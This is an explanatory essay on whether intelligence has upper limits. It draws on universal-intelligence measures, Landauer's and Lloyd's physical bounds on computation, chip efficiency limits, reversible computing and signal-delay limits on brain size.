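# Whether intelligence has physical and computational ceilings

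## What a ceiling on intelligence would be

A ceiling on intelligence is a level of capability that a thinking system cannot exceed, either with the resources it has or with any resources. Brains and computers run on finite matter and energy, need time to move signals, and face problems that can grow too hard for any machine to solve. Philosophers and computer scientists have asked whether such constraints limit how capable any mind can become and, if so, whether the limit is just above the best human minds or so high that it hardly matters.

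The question became more urgent with an argument that the mathematician I. J. Good published in 1965. He reasoned that a machine far better than people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, so it could build a better successor, which could build a better one still. He called this an "intelligence explosion". If a ceiling exists, the explosion has to stop at or below it, so the ceiling's height limits how capable the machines can become. The same applies to slower progress, in which companies build better AI systems every year.

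In noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe), no player, however clever, can force a win against an opponent who plays correctly. A child who has learnt the right replies will draw every game against a supercomputer. In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), the computer scientist Marcus Hutter imagined a world made up only of such games. Once a player there has an optimal strategy, the player cannot improve, and a faster computer only produces the same draws sooner. The real world is far richer, and Hutter allowed that intelligence there may have no upper limit.

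### Performance or efficiency

Where a ceiling lies depends on what one takes intelligence to be. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter took ten definitions of human intelligence, most of them by psychologists, in *Universal Intelligence* (2007), and boiled them down to "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then turned the phrase into mathematics. An agent (a person, an animal, a program) receives observations and a reward, chooses an action, receives the next observation and reward, and so on. An environment is whatever sits at the other end of this exchange: a game, an exam, a job. The agent's universal intelligence, written Υ, is

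Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment, and the sum runs over every environment a computer could simulate. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in that environment, on a scale where no total exceeds 1. K(μ) is the length, in binary digits, of the shortest program that describes the environment. Each extra digit halves the environment's weight in the sum, so an environment with a ten-digit description has a weight of 1/1,024 and one with a twenty-digit description has a weight of about one millionth. This weighting follows Occam's razor, the preference for simple explanations over complicated ones.

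This score depends mostly on generality. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue excelled in one complicated environment and failed everywhere else, so it ranks below a crude learner that only keeps a table of which action led to reward after which observation. AIXI, a mathematical ideal that no computer can run, has the maximum score. Hutter gives the range of Υ as zero to one, so the score has an upper bound just as an exam has full marks. That bound alone doesn't show how much the best possible agent could do that people cannot.

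The measure has known weaknesses. No program can compute K exactly, so Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, needed an approximation before they could test anything. The ranking of two agents can also change with the programming language used to measure description length. *Universal Intelligence* acknowledges this but expects the effect to be small for highly capable agents. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) raises a more basic objection. It endorses the link to performance across many environments but rejects Occam's razor as grounds for the weights. The exact weights seldom matter for arguments about ceilings. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report co-written by Legg and Hutter, does not apply the formula literally. It uses the formula as a basis for the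 looser idea of performance across a very broad range of tasks, and mentions the option of narrowing that range to tasks people care about now or will care about later. Most claims about ceilings concern intelligence in this looser sense.

François Chollet, the AI researcher who devised the ARC puzzles, thinks that performance is the wrong thing to measure. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) he defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. His full formula is long, but he gives its core as a ratio, averaged over tasks:

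(skill × generalisation) ÷ (priors + experience)

Priors are what the system already knows about the task, and experience is the relevant new information it takes in while learning. Generalisation is how far the test situations differ from the ones it practised on. If two learners start with the same knowledge and reach the same level of skill, one after ten hours of practice and the other after a thousand, the faster one is more intelligent on Chollet's account. He argues that a developer with unlimited data or unlimited built-in knowledge can produce any level of skill on a given task without making the system any better at handling unfamiliar situations.

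*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a benchmark of small unfamiliar game worlds, already scores AI agents on efficiency. An agent that needs 100 actions for a level that takes the human baseline 10 receives (10/100)², or 1%. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises the concern that a definition of intelligence so closely tied to one class of abstract puzzle may end up measuring aptitude for that class.

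The two views conflict less than their wording suggests. *Intelligence as Useful Structure* (2026) treats what a system can already do as a stock, and the gain in useful structure per unit of energy spent on learning as a flow. A trained model that has stopped learning has a flow of zero but keeps its whole stock. A learner that wasted nothing in its data would be as efficient as possible, but it could still become more capable with ten times the data. A ceiling on efficiency therefore becomes a ceiling on capability only if the inputs also run out.

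### Kinds of ceiling

A level limit caps how capable a system can become, and a rate limit caps how fast it can improve. If a system's capability, on some agreed scale, doubled every year, a level limit at a thousand times its present value would permanently stop its growth after about ten years. A rate limit of one doubling a year would let the system eventually reach any level, but a thousandfold gain would take at least about ten years. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, describes how each limit would look on a graph of capability over time. A level limit is a horizontal line that the curve approaches but never crosses. A cap on the absolute speed of improvement bends the curve towards a slanting straight line, and a cap on percentage growth bends it towards an ordinary exponential. Arguments for a rate limit are easily mistaken for arguments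 for a level limit. For instance, the years that clinical trials take are a reason to expect slow progress in medicine, but not to think that any particular cure is out of reach.

Some limits are absolute, and others hold only for a given quantity of resources. No amount of resources would let a player force a win at noughts and crosses. Chess also has a best possible way to play, but finding it by searching every line to the end is infeasible in practice, so more computing power keeps improving play. A chess program on a laptop therefore has a ceiling that a bigger computer would raise.

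Ord sorts the possible ceilings into six kinds:

- **Limits of intelligence itself.** Even a perfect reasoner would have to run experiments to learn facts. It could still lose a game in which the other side starts with a large advantage, and it might find chaotic systems or other agents impossible to predict.
- **Limits per unit of resource.** With the best possible algorithms and hardware, a civilisation in our solar system still has one star out of the galaxy's 200 billion, and expansion beyond it is slow.
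- **Limits of the hardware paradigm.** The best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics permits.
- **Limits of the algorithmic paradigm.** The best possible neural network may likewise fall far short of the best use of the same computing power.
- **Limits of training data.** The data that developers have or could gather lack much of what people never put into words, and much of the context around what they do.
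- **Earlier limits.** Progress may stall below all of these because of some shortcoming in the system that began the climb.

Only the limits of intelligence itself apply to every system, whatever its resources. Engineers could in principle move each of the others by gathering more matter, changing the chip or the algorithm, collecting different data, or starting again from a better design. An improving system meets the lowest limit first. Ord thinks people often miss that a self-improving AI might therefore stop at the limits of silicon, and that two projects with different starting designs might stop at different levels. An AI stopped by the limits of silicon would be much less capable than the omniscient or perfectly rational one that writers sometimes picture because they assume that only the limits of intelligence itself would stop it.

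### Why the scale matters

Claims that progress is slowing down, or nearing a ceiling, depend on the units more than is usually admitted. Chess ratings show how. Under the usual statistical model each player has a strength, and the odds that one player beats another are the ratio of their strengths. The familiar Elo rating is the logarithm of that strength, on a scale where 400 points correspond to a factor of ten in the odds. Imagine a program that starts level with a fixed opponent rated 2,000 and gains 400 points every decade (leaving draws aside):

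| | Elo rating | Odds of beating the opponent | Share of games won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2,000 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| After 10 years | 2,400 | 10 to 1 | 90.9% |
| After 20 years | 2,800 | 100 to 1 | 99.0% |
| After 30 years | 3,200 | 1,000 to 1 | 99.9% |

All three columns describe the same games, but the rating rises linearly, the odds rise exponentially, and the share of wins levels off as if the program had reached a limit. Ord points out that papers reporting merely linear progress in computer chess use a logarithmic measure, and could just as truthfully have reported exponential progress.

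A change of scale can turn a bounded quantity into an unbounded one. Hutter considers a chess program whose intelligence, I, rises towards a maximum of 1, and then measures it by 1/(1 − I) instead. Scores of 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999 become 10, 100 and 1,000, and the new score goes to infinity as I approaches 1. Hutter finds the original scale more natural, since a program at 0.999 plays only slightly better than one at 0.99. But if I is the fraction of tasks that a system gets right, then 1/(1 − I) is the average number of tasks per failure, which is an ordinary engineering measure and the one that matters to people who have to deal with the failures. Ord uses reliability and time between failures, which are related in the same way, to show that a measure of AI capability could go to infinity without anything miraculous happening.

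Scales can also hide progress. ARC-AGI-3 scores each level by the square of the ratio of human actions to the agent's actions, but caps the score at 115%. An agent that finished a level in half the human number of actions would therefore score 115% instead of 400%.

Any such relabelling keeps the order of systems from worse to better, so if one system is the best possible, it remains the best in every unit. The distance to the top can change, so a statement such as "humans are at 90% of the maximum" means very little without a reason to prefer that scale. Headroom, the distance between a present system and a ceiling, is easier to state for physical quantities, where a factor of ten means the same thing to everyone.

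### The quantities that could run out

Most proposed ceilings concern a handful of such quantities. An operation is one elementary step of computation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers, and engineers rate hardware in operations per second. A bit is the information in the answer to one yes-or-no question, and n bits can distinguish 2ⁿ possibilities. For example, each of the nine squares in a noughts-and-crosses grid can contain a nought, contain a cross or be blank. That gives 3⁹ = 19,683 arrangements, so 15 bits (32,768 possibilities) are enough to record any position.

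Latency is the time between sending a signal and its arrival, and bandwidth is the amount of information that a channel carries per second. People often confuse the two. A van that takes a day to deliver a thousand hard drives of 20 terabytes each has a bandwidth of nearly two trillion bits per second, but a latency of one day. Adding more vans would raise the bandwidth without changing the latency.

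Work is parallel when many workers can do its parts at the same time, and serial when each step needs the result of the one before. One person adding a million numbers must do 999,999 additions in a row. Half a million people can finish in 20 rounds by adding the numbers in pairs, then adding the results in pairs, and so on. The serial depth of this method, meaning the length of its longest chain of dependent steps, is 20, and more helpers cannot reduce it. Helpers cannot speed up a treasure hunt in which each clue gives the location of the next.

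All of these quantities appear in the transformer, the design behind most current language models. A transformer is a large mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Software first cuts a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a list of numbers. These lists pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step adds information from earlier tokens to each token, weighted by relevance, and another step then transforms each token separately. The model finally outputs a probability for every possible next token. In training, the computer compares these probabilities with the actual next token and adjusts all the parameters slightly to make that token more likely, repeating this across an enormous body of text. Because the computer has the whole text from the start, it can work on all positions of a passage in parallel.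 Developers then usually add reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the parameters are adjusted to favour whatever earned a high score. When the finished model runs, its parameters normally stay fixed, and it produces its answer serially because each new token depends on the ones already written. Developers can let a model write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, which adds serial steps but takes more time and computing power. Researchers call this test-time compute.

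### What an argument for a ceiling has to establish

It takes more than a bound on one of these quantities to show that intelligence has a ceiling. The argument needs four premises:

1. Some quantity has an upper bound.
2. More intelligence needs more of that quantity.
3. Nothing can substitute for it.
4. The system reaches the bound early enough to matter.

Noughts and crosses satisfies all of these conditions. A player can do no better than draw against an opponent who makes no mistakes, better play would have to mean a better result than a draw, the game offers no other kind of success, and a child can learn to reach this limit in an afternoon. Outside such simple games, it is often easy to establish a bound but harder to show that the other conditions hold.

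How much a limit on computing power would limit intelligence depends on how capability grows with computing power. Suppose computing power can grow by a factor of a million before reaching a physical limit. If capability rises in proportion to computing power, it can also grow a millionfold. If each tenfold increase in computing power adds only one fixed step of capability, capability can rise by only six steps. Genewein and colleagues consider both patterns, and anything in between, possible for frontier AI. They also note that mathematical proofs of hardness often concern the worst case, the hardest input of a given size, and that approximate methods often do well in practice with far less computing than the worst case demands.

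Many arguments for a ceiling are weakest in how they treat substitution. A seventeenth-century astronomer could do only so many steps of arithmetic in a day, but tables of logarithms got round that limit by turning long multiplications into additions. In AI, better algorithms similarly substitute for more chips. Genewein and colleagues estimate that algorithms have improved about threefold a year over the past decade, based on how much computing it takes to match a fixed level of performance, such as that of the 2012 image-recognition network AlexNet. At that pace, five years of better algorithms have the same effect as 243 times as many chips, which is why forecasters prefer to count effective compute, physical computation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. A cap on the number of chips would therefore not cap capability until algorithms could improve no further,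 a limit that exists because some algorithm is the best possible for a given task and machine.

Whether a bound is low enough to matter depends on what one wants to know. Hutter accepts that physics probably rules out infinite progress in finite time, but he thinks today's computers are so far below the physical limits that turning the whole planet into the best possible computer would still produce a vastly different world. A limit that distant is little help in predicting whether AI will outgrow human institutions. Genewein and colleagues list the speed of light, the energy needed to erase information, the time that experiments take and the theorems on what no program can compute, and they conclude that these limits do not readily settle whether a superintelligence could cure ageing or simulate a full human brain.

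## Energy, speed and memory limits from physics

Physics sets bounds on how little heat a computer can give off, how fast it can change state and how much it can store. These bounds are the obvious place to look for a ceiling on intelligence because they apply whatever the computer is made of. They also apply to living things, and Scharf and Witkowski (2023) use them in *Rebuilding the Habitable Zone From the Bottom Up with Computational Zones* to ask where in the universe life and other forms of computation could exist.

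### The energy needed to erase a bit

The physicist Rolf Landauer showed in 1961 that erasing one bit of information at temperature T releases at least kT ln 2 joules of heat. Here k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin) and ln 2 is about 0.693.

When a computer resets a memory cell to 0, whether it held a 0 or a 1, two possible states of the cell become one. The microscopic laws of physics never merge two states into one, so the difference between them must remain somewhere. If no other part of the computer holds it, it ends up in the random motion of the surrounding molecules, which is heat. The minimum heat follows from Boltzmann's formula for entropy, S = k ln W, where W is the number of possible states. Going from two states to one lowers the cell's entropy by k ln 2, so the entropy of the surroundings must rise by at least that much, which at temperature T requires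 at least kT ln 2 joules of heat.

At 300 kelvin, the temperature of a warm room, the limit is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit erased. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, or 20 joules a second, which would be enough for about 7 × 10²¹ erasures a second at this limit. A gigawatt, the output of a large power station, would be enough for about 3.5 × 10²⁹.

The minimum energy needed to erase a bit falls with temperature. At 3 kelvin it is a hundredth of its room-temperature value, but a refrigerator on Earth would use at least as much energy as this saves. A more important limitation of Landauer's principle is that it applies only to erasing information, which a computer doesn't have to do.

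### Speed and memory

A second bound limits a computer's speed according to the energy it holds, whether or not any of that energy becomes heat. Each operation must put the computer in a state that a measurement could distinguish from the previous one. Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin proved in 1998 that a quantum system with average energy E needs at least h/4E seconds for such a change, where h is Planck's constant, 6.63 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. The system can therefore perform at most 4E/h operations per second, or about 6 × 10³³ for each joule. Seth Lloyd specifies in *Computational capacity of the universe* that E counts only the energy above that of the system's lowest-energy state.

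Lloyd had already explored the consequences of this bound in *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000). Running operations in parallel does not get around it, because if a designer splits the same energy among a thousand logic gates (the parts that carry out single operations), each gate runs a thousand times slower and the total number of operations per second stays the same. Small quantum computers already reach the bound when they flip single bits.

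Hans Bremermann proposed an older limit in 1962 that is still cited. Writers usually give it as mc²/h, or 1.4 × 10⁵⁰ bits per second per kilogram, which is a quarter of what the Margolus–Levitin bound gives for the same mass. Lloyd reports that critics accused Bremermann of misreading the uncertainty relation between energy and time. Landauer distrusted such derivations generally. He joked that anyone could write E = h/t on a napkin over lunch and call it a fundamental limit, and that the trouble begins when people publish the result (quoted in Sandberg 1999, *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects*).

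For memory, the physicist Jacob Bekenstein found that a region of radius R containing energy E can hold at most

I = 2πER / (ħc ln 2)

bits, where c is the speed of light and ħ is h/2π. Quantum uncertainty blurs states that lie too close together, so a finite region with finite energy has only a finite number of distinguishable states. In terms of mass, the bound is 2.6 × 10⁴³ bits per kilogram per metre of radius. A one-kilogram ball with a volume of one litre could hold no more than 1.6 × 10⁴² bits. Sandberg calculates about 4 million bits for a hydrogen atom, and warns that the Bekenstein bound is much looser in practice than a limit worked out from thermodynamics.

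### The ultimate laptop

Lloyd combined the bounds by imagining a one-kilogram, one-litre computer that runs as fast and stores as much as physics allows. He called it the "ultimate laptop".

By E = mc², one kilogram of matter is equivalent to 9 × 10¹⁶ joules. Putting this into the formula for maximum speed, 4E/h, where h is Planck's constant, gives a one-kilogram computer a limit of 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second.

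To find the memory limit, Lloyd calculated how many states a litre containing that much energy could be in. The number is greatest when the energy is spread out as hot radiation at 5.9 × 10⁸ kelvin. The entropy of this radiation is 4E/3T, or 2 × 10⁸ joules per kelvin, and dividing by k ln 2 converts it to 2.1 × 10³¹ bits. Lloyd did not know every type of particle that might exist at such energies, but this hardly affects the answer, because ten thousand times as many types would raise the entropy only tenfold. His figure is nearly a hundred billion times smaller than the Bekenstein bound for the same kilogram and litre.

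Nobody could build this machine. To use all its energy, it would have to convert all its matter into radiation, and Lloyd compares the result to a thermonuclear explosion. The programmer would have to steer every particle in the explosion through the steps of a calculation.

Errors are another obstacle, because a computer has to detect wrong bits and expel them as heat through its surface. Lloyd found that the laptop would overheat unless it made fewer than one error in 10¹⁰ operations. Even at that error rate, about 4 × 10²⁶ watts would have to flow through it, which is roughly the power output of the Sun and enough to replace the laptop's entire mass-energy in less than a nanosecond.

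He also considered a kilogram of ordinary matter, which holds about 10²⁵ atomic nuclei. If each nucleus stored a bit and changed state 10¹⁵ times a second, the total would be 10⁴⁰ operations per second. Faster switching would tear the material apart because, as Sandberg notes, the energies involved would exceed those of the bonds between atoms. *Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing* argues that gravity lowers the ultimate laptop's speed limit by a factor of a thousand for parallel work and a billion for serial work. For the ordinary-matter computer, the reduction is only about a factor of ten.

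Heat would stop most computers long before they reached these speeds. If the ordinary-matter computer erased one bit in each operation at room temperature, Landauer's bound implies that it would give off at least 2.9 × 10¹⁹ watts, over a hundred times the sunlight that reaches the Earth. A gigawatt is enough for only 3.5 × 10²⁹ erasures a second, and the machine would need nearly thirty billion times as many. Landauer's bound is therefore far more restrictive than the Margolus–Levitin bound for any computer that erases bits as it runs.

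### How far silicon is from the limit

AI chips mainly perform floating-point operations, which add or multiply two numbers stored in a kind of binary scientific notation. The chipmaker NVIDIA rates a 100-megawatt data centre full of its latest Vera Rubin systems at a peak of 1.4 × 10²¹ such operations per second on 4-bit numbers, or 1.6 × 10²⁰ on 16-bit numbers. At the 4-bit peak, each operation uses 7 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules, enough to erase 25 million bits at Landauer's limit.

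Part of this gap is unavoidable because one floating-point operation erases many bits. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) considers operations on 8-bit numbers. Each operation turns two numbers into one, which erases 8 bits, and the intermediate steps erase a few more. Forethought rounds the total to 10 erasures per operation, which leaves room for chips to become several million times more efficient.

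But nobody knows how to build a conventional chip that is anywhere near that good. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimated how far the present technology could go. CMOS is the transistor technology behind nearly all processors. They multiplied the energy of one transistor switch by the number of switches in a 4-bit operation, then added the energy needed to charge the wires:

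- **Energy per switch.** A transistor working right at Landauer's limit would be unreliable, because random heat could flip it. Reliable switching needs roughly 10 to 100 times more, and they allowed for 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸ joules.
- **Switches per operation.** A bare 4-bit multiplier needs about 300 transistors, of which some 10% switch at a time, so the minimum is about 30. Real chips also need control circuits, which could raise the number to 3,000.
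- **Wires.** Each signal has to charge a length of wire, and this takes energy in proportion to the wire's length and the square of the voltage. Wires shrink less helpfully than transistors do, and they probably account for most of the energy that chips now use in switching.

Sampling across these ranges gave a central estimate of 4.7 × 10¹⁵ four-bit operations per joule. To compare this with NVIDIA's H100, a leading AI chip of 2023, Ho and colleagues assumed that a 16-bit operation uses 16 times as much energy as a 4-bit one. They found that energy efficiency could improve about 200-fold, and their summary of the paper gives a range of 50- to 1,000-fold.

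| | Joules | Equivalent number of bit erasures at 300 K |
|---|---|---|
| Erasing one bit at Landauer's limit | 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ | 1 |
| 8-bit operation with 10 erasures | 2.9 × 10⁻²⁰ | 10 |
| 4-bit operation, best possible CMOS (central estimate) | 2.1 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 74,000 |
| 4-bit operation, Vera Rubin data centre | 7.1 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 25 million |
| 16-bit operation, Vera Rubin data centre | 6.3 × 10⁻¹³ | 220 million |
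| Reading one bit from a separate memory chip | 5 × 10⁻¹² | 1.7 billion |

The last row uses typical figures that Ho and colleagues collected. Fetching a bit from memory can take far more energy than calculating with it, so a designer can save a lot of energy by moving data less, even with the same transistors.

Most of this room for improvement remains even with NVIDIA's Vera Rubin. Based on NVIDIA's figures, efficiency could still rise by a factor of about 180 for 16-bit operations and 340 for 4-bit ones before reaching the same central estimate. The comparison is rough because these figures cover a whole data centre, while the H100 figure covers only the chip. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) reports that efficiency has historically doubled every two years. If that continued, conventional silicon would reach its limit in the early 2040s.

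That date deserves some scepticism. In the early 2000s, the chip industry forecast that leakage (current that trickles through transistors even when they are not switching) would overtake every other use of power within the decade. It didn't, and in the 2010s manufacturers adopted the FinFET, a new transistor shape that leaks far less. Ho and colleagues' estimate covers only digital chips that keep memory and logic apart and do not recover the energy they use in switching, so in Ord's terms it is a limit of the hardware paradigm.

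Even the conventional limit would leave room for enormous amounts of computing. Ho and colleagues calculate that a year of the world's entire energy supply, at 2021 levels, could power about 10³⁵ sixteen-bit operations on the best possible CMOS chips. That is about ten billion times what OpenAI used to train GPT-4, its leading model of 2023. Money would run short before energy did, because chips cost much more than the electricity they use. At 2023 prices, an H100 chip cost $30,000 and used about $3,000 worth of electricity over five years. But if chips became very cheap, the price of energy would still set a minimum price for computing.

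### Computing without erasing

John von Neumann speculated in the 1950s that every logical operation must dissipate at least kT ln 2 of energy. Landauer showed that this minimum applies only to operations that lose information. NOT, which turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, loses none, because the input can be worked out from the output. AND, which outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1, loses information because an output of 0 could have come from any of three pairs of inputs.

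Reversible computing replaces operations that lose information with ones that can run backwards. The Toffoli gate, for example, takes three bits, leaves the first two unchanged, and flips the third only if the first two are both 1. If the third bit starts at 0, the gate computes the AND of the first two without losing their values.

A computer that never erased anything would soon fill its memory. In 1973 Charles Bennett showed how to run any computation reversibly. The machine records its intermediate results, copies out the answer, and then runs the calculation backwards, which returns the memory to its blank starting state without erasing anything. In the simplest version this roughly doubles the number of steps and temporarily needs a lot of extra memory. In principle such a machine has no minimum energy use per operation, so Landauer's bound no longer limits how much computing a gigawatt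 can power.

In practice a reversible computer also has to run slowly. An ordinary chip switches its voltage abruptly and wastes the energy stored in its wires each time. A reversible chip raises and lowers the voltage gradually so that it can recover most of that energy. In the simplest circuit model, an operation that takes ten times as long wastes a tenth as much energy. Ten slow chips could then do the same total work as one fast chip with a tenth of the energy, but the buyer would have to pay for all ten, and a task whose steps must run in sequence would take ten times as long.

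Correcting errors still takes energy, because the computer has to erase the wrong bits. Lloyd puts the minimum at kT ln 2 per bit. The total was unmanageably large for the ultimate laptop, but it is tiny at ordinary speeds. A machine that performed 10²⁰ operations a second and got one bit wrong in every 10¹⁰ operations would have to erase 10¹⁰ bits a second, which takes at least about 3 × 10⁻¹¹ watts. The circuits that find the errors would use far more power.

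The best-known attempt to sell such chips comes from Vaire, a London start-up. In May 2025 the company said early tests suggested it could halve the electricity needed for many computations, a claim nobody had independently verified when Kahn (2025) reported it in *Fortune*. Its test chip, Ice River, ran in August 2025 and used about 30% less energy than a regular chip doing the same computation, according to Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy*. Vaire's co-founder Hannah Earley told eeNews Europe that the team had kept the chip's logic to simple circuits such as adders and put more of its effort into the resonator, the part that recycles the energy.

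Ice River's 30% saving is about what the AI chip industry gets from one year of ordinary progress, so for now the chip matters as a demonstration. It ran at 500 megahertz, according to Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing*, compared with 1.83 gigahertz for an H100. Aatmesh Shrivastava, a computer engineer at Northeastern University, told Science News that the technology would take a long time to become mainstream. He said reversible chips run cooler, so designers can pack them more tightly to make up for their slowness, but this raises the cost. FirstPrinciples cites theoretical estimates of up to a 4,000-fold gain in efficiency, though so far no chip has come close to delivering such large gains. It says Vaire plans a commercially competitive chip for 2027 or 2028.

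### From operations to intelligence

Given their assumptions, the bounds are about as secure as anything in physics. However, they limit physical change, and most physical change is not thought. Lloyd holds that every physical system registers information merely by existing, and that the interactions of its particles can be counted as operations. By that count, a brain and a cabbage of the same mass have the same maximum number of operations per second. They differ in intelligence because their matter is organised differently, which the bounds do not cover.

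A limit on operations would limit intelligence only if more capable systems always needed more operations, and nobody has proved this. Engineers have already found ways to do the same work with fewer resources. AI developers used to calculate mostly with 32-bit or 16-bit numbers, but they have found that many tasks work nearly as well with 8 bits or even 4. By NVIDIA's figures, going from 16 bits to 4 allows almost nine times as many operations for the same power. This method has a limit, since every number needs at least one bit, but better algorithms could also reduce the number of operations.

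The computer scientist Eray Özkural (2015), in *Ultimate Intelligence Part II*, tried to close the gap by measuring learning itself in joules. He treats learning as a search for a short program that accounts for the data. The searcher tries every possible program, and each extra bit of length halves the share of the effort that a program receives. If the right program is H bits long and takes E joules to run, then finding it takes between

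E × 2ᴴ and 2 × E × 2ᴴ

joules. H is the amount of information in the concept that the learner does not already have. Özkural calls the lower figure the "conceptual jump energy", and gives similar formulas for the time and space that the search takes up.

The energy needed to search for a concept doubles with each bit of it that isn't already known. If testing a program took only the energy needed to erase one bit at Landauer's limit, a gigawatt power station could supply enough energy in a year to find a concept of roughly 120 bits. A million such power stations would add only 20 bits. Özkural applies the same reasoning to the whole universe, using Lloyd's estimate that it has performed at most 10¹²⁰ operations so far. Even a search with that many operations would not be guaranteed to find a concept of more than about 400 bits, or 50 characters of text, if it started with no relevant knowledge.

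On this account, knowledge helps a learner far more than energy does. If a 120-bit concept splits into two 60-bit parts that the learner can discover one after the other, the computation needed for the search falls by a factor of about 6 × 10¹⁷. Özkural himself stresses the importance of such incremental learning, and because of it, his 400-bit figure is not a ceiling on what anyone could ever learn.

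The formula also describes only one way to learn, which is to test complete programs blindly. When a language model is trained, each adjustment of its parameters builds on the ones before, so it learns far more than 400 bits from its training text. A learner with a better method than blind search could therefore use much less energy than Özkural's measure gives.

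## Signal delay and the size of a thinking system

Adding parts to a brain or a computer can make it more capable, but it also makes the system larger, so signals take longer to cross it. If the parts must synchronize before any of them can continue, they all wait for the slowest signal. Beyond some size, the added delay would then outweigh the benefit of extra parts. No choice of materials can eliminate the delay, because no signal travels faster than light, which moves at about 300,000 kilometres per second.

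A delay matters more if the waiting parts could have done a lot in the meantime. Sandberg therefore compares the time a signal needs to cross the system with the time of one elementary step:

S = length ÷ (signal speed × step time)

The human brain is about 10 cm wide. At 10 metres per second, a typical speed for its insulated fibres, a signal crosses it in 10 milliseconds. A neuron's elementary step takes about 1 millisecond, so a crossing takes about 10 steps. (Sandberg gets about 1 step because he assumes 100 metres per second.) A computer whose steps take one nanosecond, a billionth of a second, is a million times faster than a neuron. Light travels only 30 cm in a nanosecond, so this computer could be no more than 3 metres wide if signals were to cross it in 10 steps. If it were 300 kilometres wide, each crossing would take a million steps.

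Distances grow more slowly than the number of parts. At the same spacing, a ball with a thousand times as many parts is only ten times as wide. Closer packing would shorten the distances further, but a ball twice as wide produces eight times the heat and has only four times the surface to lose it through. By Sandberg's formula, a ball that produced as much heat per litre as a brain, and was cooled only by radiating heat from its surface at 1,000 kelvin, could be no more than about 24 metres across. A larger ball would be possible with separate radiators or with reversible chips, which are not subject to Landauer's bound.

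### Limits on the size of brains

Evolution may already have pushed the human brain close to its limit. *Biological limits to information processing in the human brain*, by Cochrane, Winter and Hardwick, concludes that the brain is within 10–20% of its absolute maximum. They define intelligence as the number of stored memories a system can compare with its present situation in a given time. They also assume that an incoming signal must be able to reach every synapse, the junction between neurons where the brain stores what it learns.

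Two delays then pull in opposite directions. Each synapse on a signal's route takes about 2 milliseconds to cross, and the fibres between them take time as well. With more connections per neuron, a signal passes through fewer synapses on its way to any given place, but the extra fibres make the brain larger. For M synapses and I connections each, the number of steps is about log M ÷ log I. Cochrane and colleagues compared three brains with 10¹⁵ synapses:

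| Connections each | Steps | Width | Time at synapses | Time in fibres |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | 1.25 cm | 100 ms | 1 ms |
| 10,000 | 4 | 10 cm | 10 ms | 10 ms |
| 10¹⁵ (all to all) | 1 | 100 m | 2 ms | 10,000 ms |

The middle row is the human brain, where the two delays are about equal. The widths in the other rows don't quite fit the paper's rule that volume grows with the number of fibres. That rule would give widths of about 6 mm and 460 metres, but the human brain would still be much the fastest.

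Thicker fibres carry signals faster, but they also enlarge the brain. By the paper's estimate, doubling the speed requires four times the volume. The brain then becomes about 1.6 times as wide, so signals cross it only about 25% sooner. Extra blood vessels reduce this gain to 15%. Blood now fills about a fourteenth of the brain, and this share doubles each time the brain's width doubles. Cooling and blood supply alone would still allow about 250 times the present volume of working tissue, so delay is the tighter limit.

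These results suggest diminishing returns more than a hard limit. Cochrane and colleagues find that the best possible brain would have about twice the volume of today's human brain, which performs only 20–30% below it. They also take the speed of synapses and the length of nerve pulses as given, so their limit applies to brains built from neurons like ours. A bigger problem is their definition of intelligence, which deliberately excludes whether a brain uses clever methods to choose its response. Two brains of the same size and speed would count as equally intelligent even if one reasoned far better.

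Douglas Fox interviewed neuroscientists and physicists for Scientific American's *The Limits of Intelligence* (2011), and some of their figures are less favourable to large brains. Vijay Balasubramanian, a physicist who studies neural coding, told him that doubling a fibre's width doubles its energy use but speeds up signals by only about 40%. It also quadruples the fibre's volume, so if all of a brain's fibres widened this way, signals would take longer to cross the brain than before.

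A cow's brain has about 100 times as many neurons as a mouse's, and the cow's neurons cannot grow large enough to be as well connected as the mouse's. Larger brains instead group neurons with similar functions into dense modules and run relatively few long fibres between them. Even so, white matter (the wiring) grows faster than grey matter, which contains the cell bodies. The theoretical neurobiologist Mark Changizi sees the many specialised areas of large brains as a way to cope with this wiring problem, and thinks they indicate little about the animal's intelligence.

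Smaller neurons would shorten the distances, but heat sometimes accidentally opens the molecular valves that produce nerve pulses. A normal fibre has so many valves that one accidental opening makes no difference. Simon Laughlin and his collaborators calculated in 2005 and 2007 that in a fibre 150 to 200 nanometres wide, one such opening can set off a pulse. The brain's thinnest fibres are already near this size and probably fire by accident about six times a second. Slightly thinner ones would do so more than 100 times a second.

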